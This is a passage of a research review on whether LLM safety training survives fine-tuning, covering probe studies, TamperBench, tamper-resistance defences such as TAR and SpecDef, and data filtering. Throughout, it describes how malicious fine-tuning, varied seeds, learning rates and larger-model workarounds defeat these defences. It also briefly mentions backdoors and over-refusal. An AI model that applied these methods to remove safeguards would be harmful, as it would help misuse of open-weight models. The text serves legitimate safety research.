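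The probe at the template's last token still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. But the distance between the two groups shrank, because the harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. With the original model's cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusal had weakened.

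Cao and colleagues scored requests on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the template's last token, a request about robbing a bank scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the request scored 0.52 and the model complied. After fine-tuning on maths problems, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

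In the same Alpaca model, the value for a request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. The value for a request about stealing personal information for fraud stayed near 1, and the model refused. Both requests still scored as harmful at their last token.

More broadly, in models with weakened refusal, the requests a model complied with had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. The original model's scores did not predict well which requests the fine-tuned models would comply with, so these were not simply the requests that were already borderline.

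The change also happened early. Cao and colleagues examined 40 of the runs at intermediate checkpoints, and 22 of those runs ended with weakened refusal. After 25 of the 200 training steps, median retention at the template's last token in those 22 runs was already 0.50, close to its final value of 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of an eventual 22 points. The internal measurement could therefore give an early warning during a run, though this would be less useful than a forecast made before the run starts.

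### How much the probes can show

Several checks make the contrast between the two positions more convincing, and some also limit what we can conclude from it. The table shows median retention for different probes and test requests. "Weakened" and "kept" describe what happened to refusal.

| Measurement | Request: weakened | Request: kept | Template: weakened | Template: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
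| Frozen probe for harmfulness | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe refitted on each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

A refitted probe recovered only some of the lost separation at the template's last token. Fine-tuning seems to have rearranged part of the information there and weakened the rest. The probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also got worse at this position. Some of the change is therefore a general effect of training on new answers, but the harmfulness probe tracked the loss of refusal much more closely.

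The near-perfect scores at the request are partly a product of the test, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and a probe could benefit from differences in style. On requests from new sources, even the original models' probes separated harmful from ordinary requests less well, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.96, and retention at the request fell to 0.84 where refusal had weakened. With its original cut-off, the probe at the request's last token flagged only 27% to 51% of these new harmful requests. The separation survived fine-tuning better than refusal did, but this probe is not a reliable detector of harm.

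Retention at the template's last token is also hard to compare across models. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B had retention between 0.42 and 0.50 even though harmful compliance had risen by at most eight points, while versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal had higher retention, between 0.57 and 0.76. The measure ranks fine-tuned versions of the same model well, but a fixed threshold across models would misjudge some of them.

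Cao and colleagues acknowledge the most important limitation, which is that a model may not use the information that a probe can read. They did not intervene on either position, so their results cannot show that the change at the template's last token causes the loss of refusal. Weng and colleagues' experiment with attention and MLPs supports a causal link between recognition and refusal, but they did not test models that fine-tuning had weakened.

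In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied frozen probes to six chat models after harmful fine-tuning had removed most of their refusals. The AUROC was still between 0.75 and 0.995, but the original cut-off often failed. In 49 of 72 measurements, it classified no more than 60% of requests correctly, when guessing would get about half right. As in Cao and colleagues' experiment, the scores had shifted but largely kept their order, so a probe's AUROC can stay high even when its original cut-off no longer works.

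Lee and colleagues also made two comparisons that make the surviving separation less impressive. A classifier based only on which words a request contained reached an AUROC of about 0.84. The probe reached 0.91 to 0.94 on the pretrained versions of three of the chat models, before any safety training, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 on the chat models. Most of what the probe detects was there before anyone taught the models to refuse, so its survival is weak evidence that safety training has survived.

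An intact representation of harmfulness is therefore not evidence that refusal is intact. A claim that safety training is durable has to address the step between recognising harm and refusing, and it also needs a behavioural test.

These results are also consistent with both reuse and replacement. The simplest interpretation is reuse, in which fine-tuning weakens the link between recognition and refusal. But a new mechanism that produces compliance and overrides an intact refusal mechanism could shift the template probe in the same way. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to restore or remove particular components in the fine-tuned model and see whether refusal returns.

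### Is refusal unusually fragile?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning weakened refusal much more than two other skills that models had acquired through training, answering science questions and recalling news articles. After training on just 100 benign Alpaca examples, Llama-3 models that had previously complied with no harmful requests complied with 60% or 86%, depending on their safety training. The difference between refusal and the other skills suggests that fine-tuning does not weaken everything a model learned recently to the same degree, so the loss of refusal needs its own explanation.

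The researchers attribute the difference to a fragile route from recognition to output. This comparison fits that explanation, but it measures only behaviour. It also compares a rise in compliance with a fall in test scores, which have no obvious common scale. A small internal change might turn many refusals into compliance while barely affecting answers to science questions.

The size of an internal change is also hard to judge. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained a small, already instruction-tuned Gemma model on harmful requests with safe answers and compared its internal states before and after. In a late layer, the two sets of states had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. When Chopra translated the same states into features with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each state using a few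 active entries from a large dictionary, the similarity was only 0.71.

Training on maths problems produced almost the same numbers, 0.97 and 0.71, so the gap is not specific to safety training. The tool may also contribute to the gap, because its dictionary was built for the original model and may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately. A forecast that safety training will "barely change" a model could be right by one measure and wrong by the other.

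### Does the training method decide where refusal sits?

Developers use several methods to teach refusal, and forecasting would be easier if each left a recognizable mechanism. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three pretrained models with each of three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

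To find the components that influence refusal, they replaced each component's activity on a harmful request with its activity on a harmless one and measured how far the model moved towards complying. They first found the five layers with the strongest effects, then tested the MLPs and the most promising attention heads in those layers. In the table, components with positive scores support refusal and those with negative scores work against it. A score of 1 would mean that replacing that component alone accounts for the whole difference between refusing and complying.

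| Model | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head dominates (−0.33) | One late MLP dominates (+0.90) | Spread across MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) | Two late MLPs with opposite effects (−0.44 and +0.25) | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs support refusal | One late MLP works against refusal (−0.36) | Late MLPs support refusal (up to +0.48) |

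The training method affects how a model refuses, but the effect varies by model. Ordinary supervised training gave Llama a mechanism dominated by a single attention head, Gemma one spread over many components, and Qwen one based mainly on MLPs. Llama's dominant head works against refusal, so removing it would make the model refuse more.

Training with reasoning had the most consistent effect on the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. In all three models, the other two methods produced directions that were more similar to each other than either was to the one from training with reasoning.

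The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised methods used 20,000 examples and ORPO used 11,179. The finished models also refused at very different rates. On one set of harmful requests, the Llama versions gave unsafe answers 34% of the time after ordinary supervised training, 7% after training with reasoning and 1% after ORPO. Some of the differences between their mechanisms may reflect how well each model learned to refuse rather than how it was trained.

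Some component rankings were more stable than others. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their test requests, the rank correlation was 0.93 for the Gemma model trained with reasoning, but only 0.45 for ordinary supervised training and 0.39 for ORPO. If many components have similar effects, small changes in the data can reorder them, which could explain the low correlations. Even two runs of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint, on the same hardware and software, classified 18 of 256 harmless prompts differently.

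Weng and colleagues' results look more uniform, with MLPs contributing more than attention to harm-specific refusal in all 18 post-trained models. The two sets of results need not conflict, because Weng and colleagues added up contributions across all layers, whereas Nguyen and colleagues looked for individual components with large effects. One attention head can have a large effect even where the MLPs contribute more in total.

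Cao and colleagues' models also had different training histories. Llama 3.1 went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while Gemma 3 learned partly from a larger model and partly through reinforcement learning. Yet in each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal had lower retention at the template's last token than every version whose refusal had not weakened. This suggests that the point in processing where refusal weakens is more predictable than the components responsible, although the study was not a controlled comparison of training methods. A forecast about that point could therefore apply to many models, while a forecast about particular heads or neurons would probably need new evidence for each model.

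## How durable is safety training when it is tested directly?

The most direct test of durability is to modify a safety-trained model in many ways and then measure how much harmful help it gives. This requires no knowledge of mechanisms. Cao and colleagues' benign runs were a mild version of this test. TamperBench, the benchmark from Hossain and colleagues, is much harsher because most of its modifications are deliberate attempts to remove refusals.

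The main experiment covered 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. These included pretrained models, post-trained models, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of modification to each model, two benign and seven malicious. They ran 40 search trials for each pairing of model and modification, or 360 per model.

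### What the scores mean

An automated grader gives each answer a StrongREJECT score between 0 and 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A model's average score is therefore not its rate of harmful compliance. A model could average 0.5 by answering half the requests specifically and convincingly and refusing the rest, or by answering every request vaguely.

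For each pairing, Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost ability, measured with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3-8B originally answered 59% of the questions correctly, so under the limit it had to stay above about 53%. When the researchers searched for the highest harmfulness score without a limit, they got a version that answered only 18% correctly.

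Even with the limit, every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one modification. Among models with seven or eight billion parameters and no special defence, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Each of the six malicious ways of changing the weights averaged at least 0.76 across models, so an attacker would not have needed to find the best one. The benign modifications did less damage, averaging 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

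Larger models did no better in a smaller set of tests. After one malicious modification, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

Someone who had never looked inside a model could have correctly predicted that all 21 would fail against a determined attacker. Mechanistic forecasts have to improve on that baseline, so they are only useful where outcomes vary, such as between benign datasets or when the attacker has a small budget.

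### Does post-training make models harder to tamper with?

TamperBench tested pretrained and post-trained versions of several models, and the results differed by model family. Post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful after tampering than their pretrained counterparts. For the four-billion-parameter model, average harmfulness after malicious modifications was 0.76 with post-training and 0.84 without. Post-trained Llama 3 models were typically more harmful than their pretrained counterparts, although the difference was very small except in the one-billion-parameter model.

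Hossain and colleagues examined the score's components to find out why. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than the pretrained ones and gave worse answers to harmful requests. The pretrained and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave better answers. The post-trained Llama models' higher scores therefore seem to reflect greater ability, and don't show that their refusals were easier to remove.

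So post-training does not consistently make a model more or less resistant. Anyone forecasting durability would also have to specify whether they are predicting refusals or the quality of the answers, because a single harmfulness score combines the two.

### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training isn't designed to survive an attacker, but some methods are. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced an early one in 2024, called TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance). It trains a model against simulated attacks. In each round, the method fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next attack will achieve less. If θ stands for the model's weights, the aim is to minimize

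λ₁ × [average unsafety of attack(θ)] + λ₂ × [loss of general ability in θ].

The two λ's set how much each goal counts. The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, while those in the final tests lasted 500 by default.

TAR's developers tested it on two kinds of safeguard. The first restricted what a model could recall about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They measured this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. After up to 26 different attacks, the protected model averaged 35.2% on biosecurity, while the best of the other methods averaged 61.3%. The second safeguard was refusing harmful requests, where TAR helped much less. After tampering, these requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model.

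The developers reported that the knowledge safeguard lowered accuracy on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and that the refusal safeguard lowered a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. They also found that resistance varied when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights, and at some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not included. A good average over 26 attacks is therefore not enough to show that a safeguard resists tampering.

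### How TAR fared in outside tests

Qi and colleagues retested TAR's knowledge safeguard and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal states for harmful material towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. However, their code always presented the examples in the same order, so every run of the attack was identical. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated the attack with five random seeds. For both defences, trying different seeds was enough to make some attacks succeed. Results also varied with the training software, small changes to the settings and the format of the test prompts.

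Two later groups tested TAR in other ways. Hossain and colleagues included it in TamperBench. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many training steps a model needed to reach 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The table compares both groups' results with those of TAR's developers.

| Source | Measure | Without TAR | With TAR |
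|---|---|---|---|
| *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* | Biosecurity accuracy, average after attacks | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* | Success of harmful requests, average after attacks | 72.5% | 63.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Worst-case harmfulness score | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Rosati and colleagues | Steps to 60% biosecurity accuracy, at four of five learning rates | 10–30 | 66–126 |

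TAR made a difference in every row, but much less than its developers' main result suggests. Even the improvement in TamperBench is hard to interpret, because the TAR model answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of the gap came from ignoring the requested answer format. TamperBench limits how much ability a model can lose during tampering, but not how much it has already lost to a defence. Some of the reduction in harmfulness may therefore come from the model giving worse answers because it is less capable.

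The comparison of training steps has a similar complication, because the undefended model started at 48% and the TAR model at 29%. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model had reached only 31% after 510 steps. A tester who tried only that rate would have concluded that the defence worked.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred?

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version claims "hundreds of steps".

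Other defences also appear less durable in independent tests than in the papers that proposed them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training *examples*. When other researchers test such defences, the best result that Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred training *steps*. One step usually processes a batch of examples, so with batches of 32, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps. The difference in units may therefore explain some of the gap, but it can't explain TAR's, because TAR's original claim was already in steps.

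Another explanation is that developers often test a defence against one fixed attack budget. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) runs the same attack for longer. The researchers applied six defences to four chat models, fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during training.

All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, and the average rise was 0.372 on the same zero-to-one scale as TamperBench. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness. A defence called VAA was the one clear exception. It kept harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr-7B-β, though not on every model. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, so the attacker would not have gained a very useful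 model.

Zloczower and colleagues trace this pattern to how the defences work. They surveyed fifteen and found that each relies on limited assumptions about the attacker. Some protect the model against changes up to a certain size, and others, like TAR, prepare it for a short simulated attack. Some try to remove useful information from its internal states, or to make harmful training damage its general ability. Once the weights are public, nothing maintains this protection, and an attacker who keeps training may move the model beyond the conditions the defence covers. Developers can't solve this by training for longer, because they have to finish before release and the attacker can decide afterwards how much to train.

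A defence can still support a more limited claim of durability. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster specifically against this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every model in this experiment reached at least 0.82, with or without this tuning. If the weaker attack is the budget B, Booster might support such a claim for Qwen3-8B, but a developer could learn little from it about what happens after the weights are public.

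Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Resistance that lasts ten times longer can therefore be a real technical improvement and still stop few attackers.

### Can a defence make hostile training too slow?

If defences mostly cause delay, a long enough delay might still make attackers give up. Rosati and colleagues studied this possibility mathematically. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in steps to reduce its loss, a measure of error on the training data. Where the loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly, these steps must be small, because large ones overshoot and make training unstable.

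Let L be an upper limit on the curvature and d the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. In the simplest case, where the loss is shaped like a bowl, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

k = √(2Ld²/ε) − 1 steps.

Making L 100 times larger makes the guaranteed speed about ten times lower. Fine-tuning a real language model is more complicated, but Rosati and colleagues argue that its speed still depends on curvature.

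They then prove that a developer can raise the curvature by increasing how strongly certain weight matrices stretch their inputs. Their defence, SpecDef, does this and adds compensating layers to keep the model's answers essentially the same. At every learning rate they tried, strong enough settings made the model break down before it could learn the harmful material, even with three optimizers designed to cope better with curvature. But SpecDef also blocks benign fine-tuning, which would remove one of the main reasons for releasing a model's weights.

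The paper's other main result is a limit on all such defences. An attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by working with a larger model, and the extra computation grows only in proportion to the model's size. Strengthening the defence doesn't help the developer much. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, making SpecDef 100 times stronger meant that the attacker had to train a model about ten times the size of the protected one, up from about four times. This increase would inconvenience an amateur but would not seriously hinder a well-funded group.

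The proof assumes that the training data is bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not amplify signals, or changes in them, too much. The basic version covers simple feed-forward networks, and extending it to transformers requires further technical conditions. Rosati and colleagues also show that, under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can give a developer unlimited control over curvature, so the limit applies to a whole class of defences, not just SpecDef.

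The result shows that a safeguard can't guarantee security if it works only by slowing training. Such a safeguard could still be useful against accidents, where nobody is trying to get around it. The result does not establish that an attacker can remove every possible safeguard with little effort.

### Refusal and ignorance

Another approach is to filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the unwanted knowledge. An attacker then has to teach the model that knowledge, whereas fine-tuning a model trained to refuse can uncover what it already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. Filtering is not safety training in the usual sense, because it happens before the model becomes an assistant.

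The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats from the text for the others. An automatic search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A weaker filter sent some flagged documents to a classifier first, to keep harmless biology documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge.

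The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards could resist. Benign fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't bring the missing knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful material.

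Rosati and colleagues' tests suggest that resistance through ignorance depends on the attacker's settings, as TAR's does. At the highest learning rate they used, one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions after about 126 steps. At the next rate down, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. These figures do not directly contradict the 10,000-step result, because O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate between those two and excluded questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original biosecurity questions right.

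Filtering a model's training data also offers little protection when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, as it might be if the model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking prevented this as long as the model was not modified further. No combination of defences held when the model was both fine-tuned and given the missing information.

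O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is enough in absolute terms. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They think good training data might be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. Their models were also small, had no instruction training, and were evaluated only on multiple-choice and similar short tests.

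The biggest limitation for safety training is that filtering seems to protect against fine-tuning that teaches dangerous knowledge, but not against fine-tuning that removes refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content in general, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this is because specialized science depends on precise facts from a small share of the training documents, while willingness to help with harmful requests does not, but they have not tested this directly. If they are right, an attacker could still fine-tune a filtered model to help plan a bank robbery, even if it remained poor at virology.

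## Does a thin mechanism imply fragility, or an integrated one durability?

Knowing what will produce a model's refusals is not the same as knowing how long they will last. Two arguments could connect them. One starts from a thin mechanism:

1. Safety training will make refusal a wrapper.
2. Wrappers are cheap to undo.
3. So refusal will be fragile.

The other starts from an integrated mechanism:

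1. Safety training will integrate refusal with the rest of the model.
2. Integrated behaviour is costly to undo.
3. So refusal will be durable.

Both arguments are logically valid, and a good mechanistic forecast could establish the first premise of either. The second premise is a general claim about how neural networks respond to training, which a forecast about one model cannot establish. If that claim is false, a developer could identify the mechanism correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about safety.

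*Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on adding safety reflections to pretraining text, argues that safety training is fragile because its mechanism is thin. According to the paper, the training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, it needs only a small fraction of the neurons, and a single direction in the model's internal states can control refusal. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a related intuition, that safety measures added late may be superficial and easy for later fine-tuning to remove.

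"Integrated" is vaguer than "thin". It could mean that refusal shares weights or components with other skills, that the model learned it early, or that a developer deliberately tied it to general ability. Refusal can have one of these properties without the others.

### Refusal that shares weights with other skills

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the weights that handles safety and nothing else. They used five Llama and Qwen models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the chat model's weights and ranked the directions in which post-training had changed them most. They then fine-tuned the chat model and split the resulting update Δ in two:

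Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ.

PΔ is the part of the update along the strongest post-training directions, and (I − P)Δ is the rest. If those directions were specific to safety, PΔ should matter a lot when the new data are harmful and very little when they are maths problems.

The table shows the results when the researchers kept only half of the directions, either the strongest half or a random half. An automated grader scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The maths scores come from models fine-tuned on maths problems, and the harmfulness scores come from models fine-tuned on harmful answers.

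| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Strongest half | Random half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Maths accuracy | 47% | 55% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 2.09 |
| Llama-2 7B | Maths accuracy | 20% | 26% | 25% | 30% |
| Llama-2 7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 3.41 |

The strongest directions made both harmful training and maths training more effective, so they were not specific to safety, though they favoured harmful training somewhat. In Llama-2 7B, they accounted for about half of the total rise in harmfulness, compared with a fifth for the random half. The two halves were nearly equal for maths.

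Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on maths problems mixed with some harmful answers, then tried to remove the harmful part of the update. Maths accuracy fell along with harmfulness. The whole harmful update also overlapped more with the maths update than with the post-training update. They concluded that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning, and found the same pattern in a small model they had trained with DPO.

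These models should have been durable according to the integrated argument, but they were not. Harmful training raised Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score most of the way back to the pretrained model's 4.27. Undoing safety didn't seem to reduce ability much. In the two Qwen models where the researchers checked this, scores on a broad knowledge test held steady after training on the mixed data, although harmfulness rose. In TamperBench, attackers also succeeded against every model while preserving at least 90% of the model's measured ability.

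The study covers only linear directions in fairly small models. Its attempt to isolate safety from the rest of post-training is also less informative than it sounds, because the safety-only version of Llama-2 7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction in a model's internal states can strongly affect refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* cites this fact, among others, as evidence of a thin mechanism. Refusal can therefore look thin in a model's internal states but integrated in its weights, and someone who applied both arguments to the same model would conclude that its refusals were both fragile and durable.

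### How unrelated training reaches refusal

Integration could even make refusal less durable. Let R(θ) measure how strongly a model with weights θ refuses harmful requests. For a small change in the weights,

change in R ≈ ∇R(θ) · Δθ,

where ∇R(θ) is the direction in which refusal would increase fastest. If maths training hardly touches the weights that refusal depends on, the product is close to zero. If the two share weights, it can be large, and nothing guarantees that it will be positive.

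In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found this kind of sharing in the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They switched off one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of true and false answers changed, then did the same for refusals and harmful answers. Many of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusal.

The researchers then pushed the model's internal states towards truthfulness. At the strongest setting, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, and harmful compliance on one set of requests rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. A gentler push raised accuracy to only 15.6% and harmful compliance to 2.2%. Such a strong push might disrupt refusal for reasons other than the overlap, but disabling the 20 heads with the most overlap also made the model comply more often.

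Benign fine-tuning had a smaller effect. After ordinary training on commonsense questions, harmful compliance rose from 0.8% to 9.2%. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the shared heads, arguing that training suppresses the heads that support false answers and weakens refusal as a side effect. However, when only a small set of added weights was trained, the model learned the task much better (81% accuracy, compared with 59%) and harmful compliance reached only 2.9%. Learning the task therefore doesn't always weaken refusal by the same amount.

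Identifying the features for refusal inside the shared heads and preventing training from changing them also reduced the damage, keeping harmful compliance at 0.6% with 83% accuracy on the task. Refusal and truthfulness apparently use some different features within the heads they share.

The best evidence that removing integrated refusal also damages a model's other abilities comes from switching off neurons. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified neurons that were especially active when models refused. Switching these off raised the rate of harmful answers by 13 percentage points and lowered maths accuracy by 18 points. Switching off random neurons lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2 points and maths accuracy by 7.

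Fine-tuning does not have to delete them, though. Training on GSM8K's maths problems increased the rate of harmful answers by an average of 6.5 points in four standard models, and by 3.6 points in four mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each word. Results varied widely, and several models barely changed. In a control experiment where models only had to copy text from similar problems, the average change was close to zero, so the damage seems to have come from learning to reason rather than from seeing maths problems.

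Yan and colleagues also calculated an entanglement score, which is high when the neurons' activity shrinks on harmful requests and grows on maths problems. Across checkpoints, a higher score usually went with more harmful answers. The correlation averaged 0.65 across four models (range 0.30 to 0.89), but only 0.06 for random neurons. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an integrated mechanism made safety training durable. The score is also a diagnosis rather than a forecast, because it uses changes that training has already caused.

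The conflict between reasoning and refusal may be small at each step. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that the directions for correct reasoning and refusal had a cosine similarity of about −0.13. A step of length 1 towards better reasoning would therefore move the model's internal states 0.13 away from refusal. Most of the movement is harmless, but the similarity was consistently negative, so the small shifts away from refusal could add up over a long training run.

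### Integration by design

A developer can try to make the premise about integration true. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, trained models so that learning to give harmful answers would damage their general ability. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful data and g_b the gradient for benign data. Their method, SEAM, adds the term

cosine similarity(g_h, g_b)

to the quantity that training minimizes. At −1, the two gradients point in opposite directions, and each step towards harmful answers is a step away from general ability.

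Wang and colleagues report that the resulting models stayed mostly harmless after light harmful training and became useless after heavy harmful training. This kind of integration would make refusal hard to undo without damaging the model. But ordinary safety training includes no term that creates it, and the Qwen models' steady knowledge scores suggest that shared directions alone don't produce the effect. SEAM also sets up the conflict before release, so nothing maintains the protection once an attacker starts changing the weights, a problem Zloczower and colleagues identified in other defences.

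### Does learning safety earlier help?

Teaching safety during pretraining might integrate it more deeply, and some results are encouraging. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), models learned to recognize a special tag on harmful text, either during pretraining or only during fine-tuning. After benign training on GSM8K, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time against the models that learned the tag during pretraining and 30% against the others. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that a standard model also kept its safety better under GSM8K training if it had first learned from a safety-pretrained model.

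Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result for refusal in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short reflections on values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, either from the start or only near the end, and compared the resulting three-billion-parameter models with models trained without reflections. All the models then received the same post-training.

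When the researchers trained the finished models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. They counted a request as successful if any of five answers complied. Early reflections did not clearly protect refusal, but they did have a lasting effect on values. Models that had seen them from the start still made the best choices in moral dilemmas, although every model's choices got worse.

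Minder and colleagues also found evidence that the earlier success may have come partly from the model refusing too readily in general. In their tests, a published model from the *Safety Pretraining* project refused 33% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own models of similar size. With different post-training, it refused fewer harmless prompts but was easier to trick.

These comparisons varied when models learned about safety, but none measured how integrated refusal was, so they can't show that integration caused the differences. The later data seem to have mattered more for refusal. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, the success rate of harmful requests returned to about 2% in every model.

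### Thin mechanisms that last

The premise that wrappers are easy to undo is also doubtful. In the counting experiments by Jain and colleagues, reverse fine-tuning took longer to undo the clearest example of a wrapper than to restore a skill that fine-tuning had mostly reused. A wrapper can also last indefinitely if later training never weakens it. Under the formula for the change in R, even a mechanism made of very few weights survives an update that doesn't affect refusal.

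Refusal survived in 54 of the 138 models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned, although fine-tuning changed the models' internal states. At the last token before the answer, the internal state for a typical request moved by 0.84 times the original distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Most of that movement was in directions that barely affected the frozen probe. Nobody has shown that refusal in these models is a wrapper, but the results show that refusal can survive substantial internal change.

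Whether fine-tuning affects refusal depends on the model as well as the data. Fine-tuning on GSM8K left refusal almost unchanged in seven of the eight chat models, but it raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 percentage points.

Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, are another possible counterexample. *Beyond Safe Data* notes that deliberately implanted backdoors have survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. It lists this as evidence that safety training is shallow, but it is also a case of a narrow addition to a model persisting through further training. This may be because training without the trigger puts little pressure on the behaviour. The comparison is only suggestive, since a behaviour that rarely appears doesn't necessarily have a thin mechanism.

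Redundancy can also protect a thin mechanism. Yu and colleagues found several small circuits in one checkpoint that could each produce refusals, so a model might lose one and still refuse. Suppose a model has three such circuits and a fine-tuning run has a 30% chance of disabling each. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.3³, or about 3%. But they probably aren't independent, because training that rewards compliance acts on everything that contributes to refusal. If the circuits always failed together, the chance of losing all three would be 30%.

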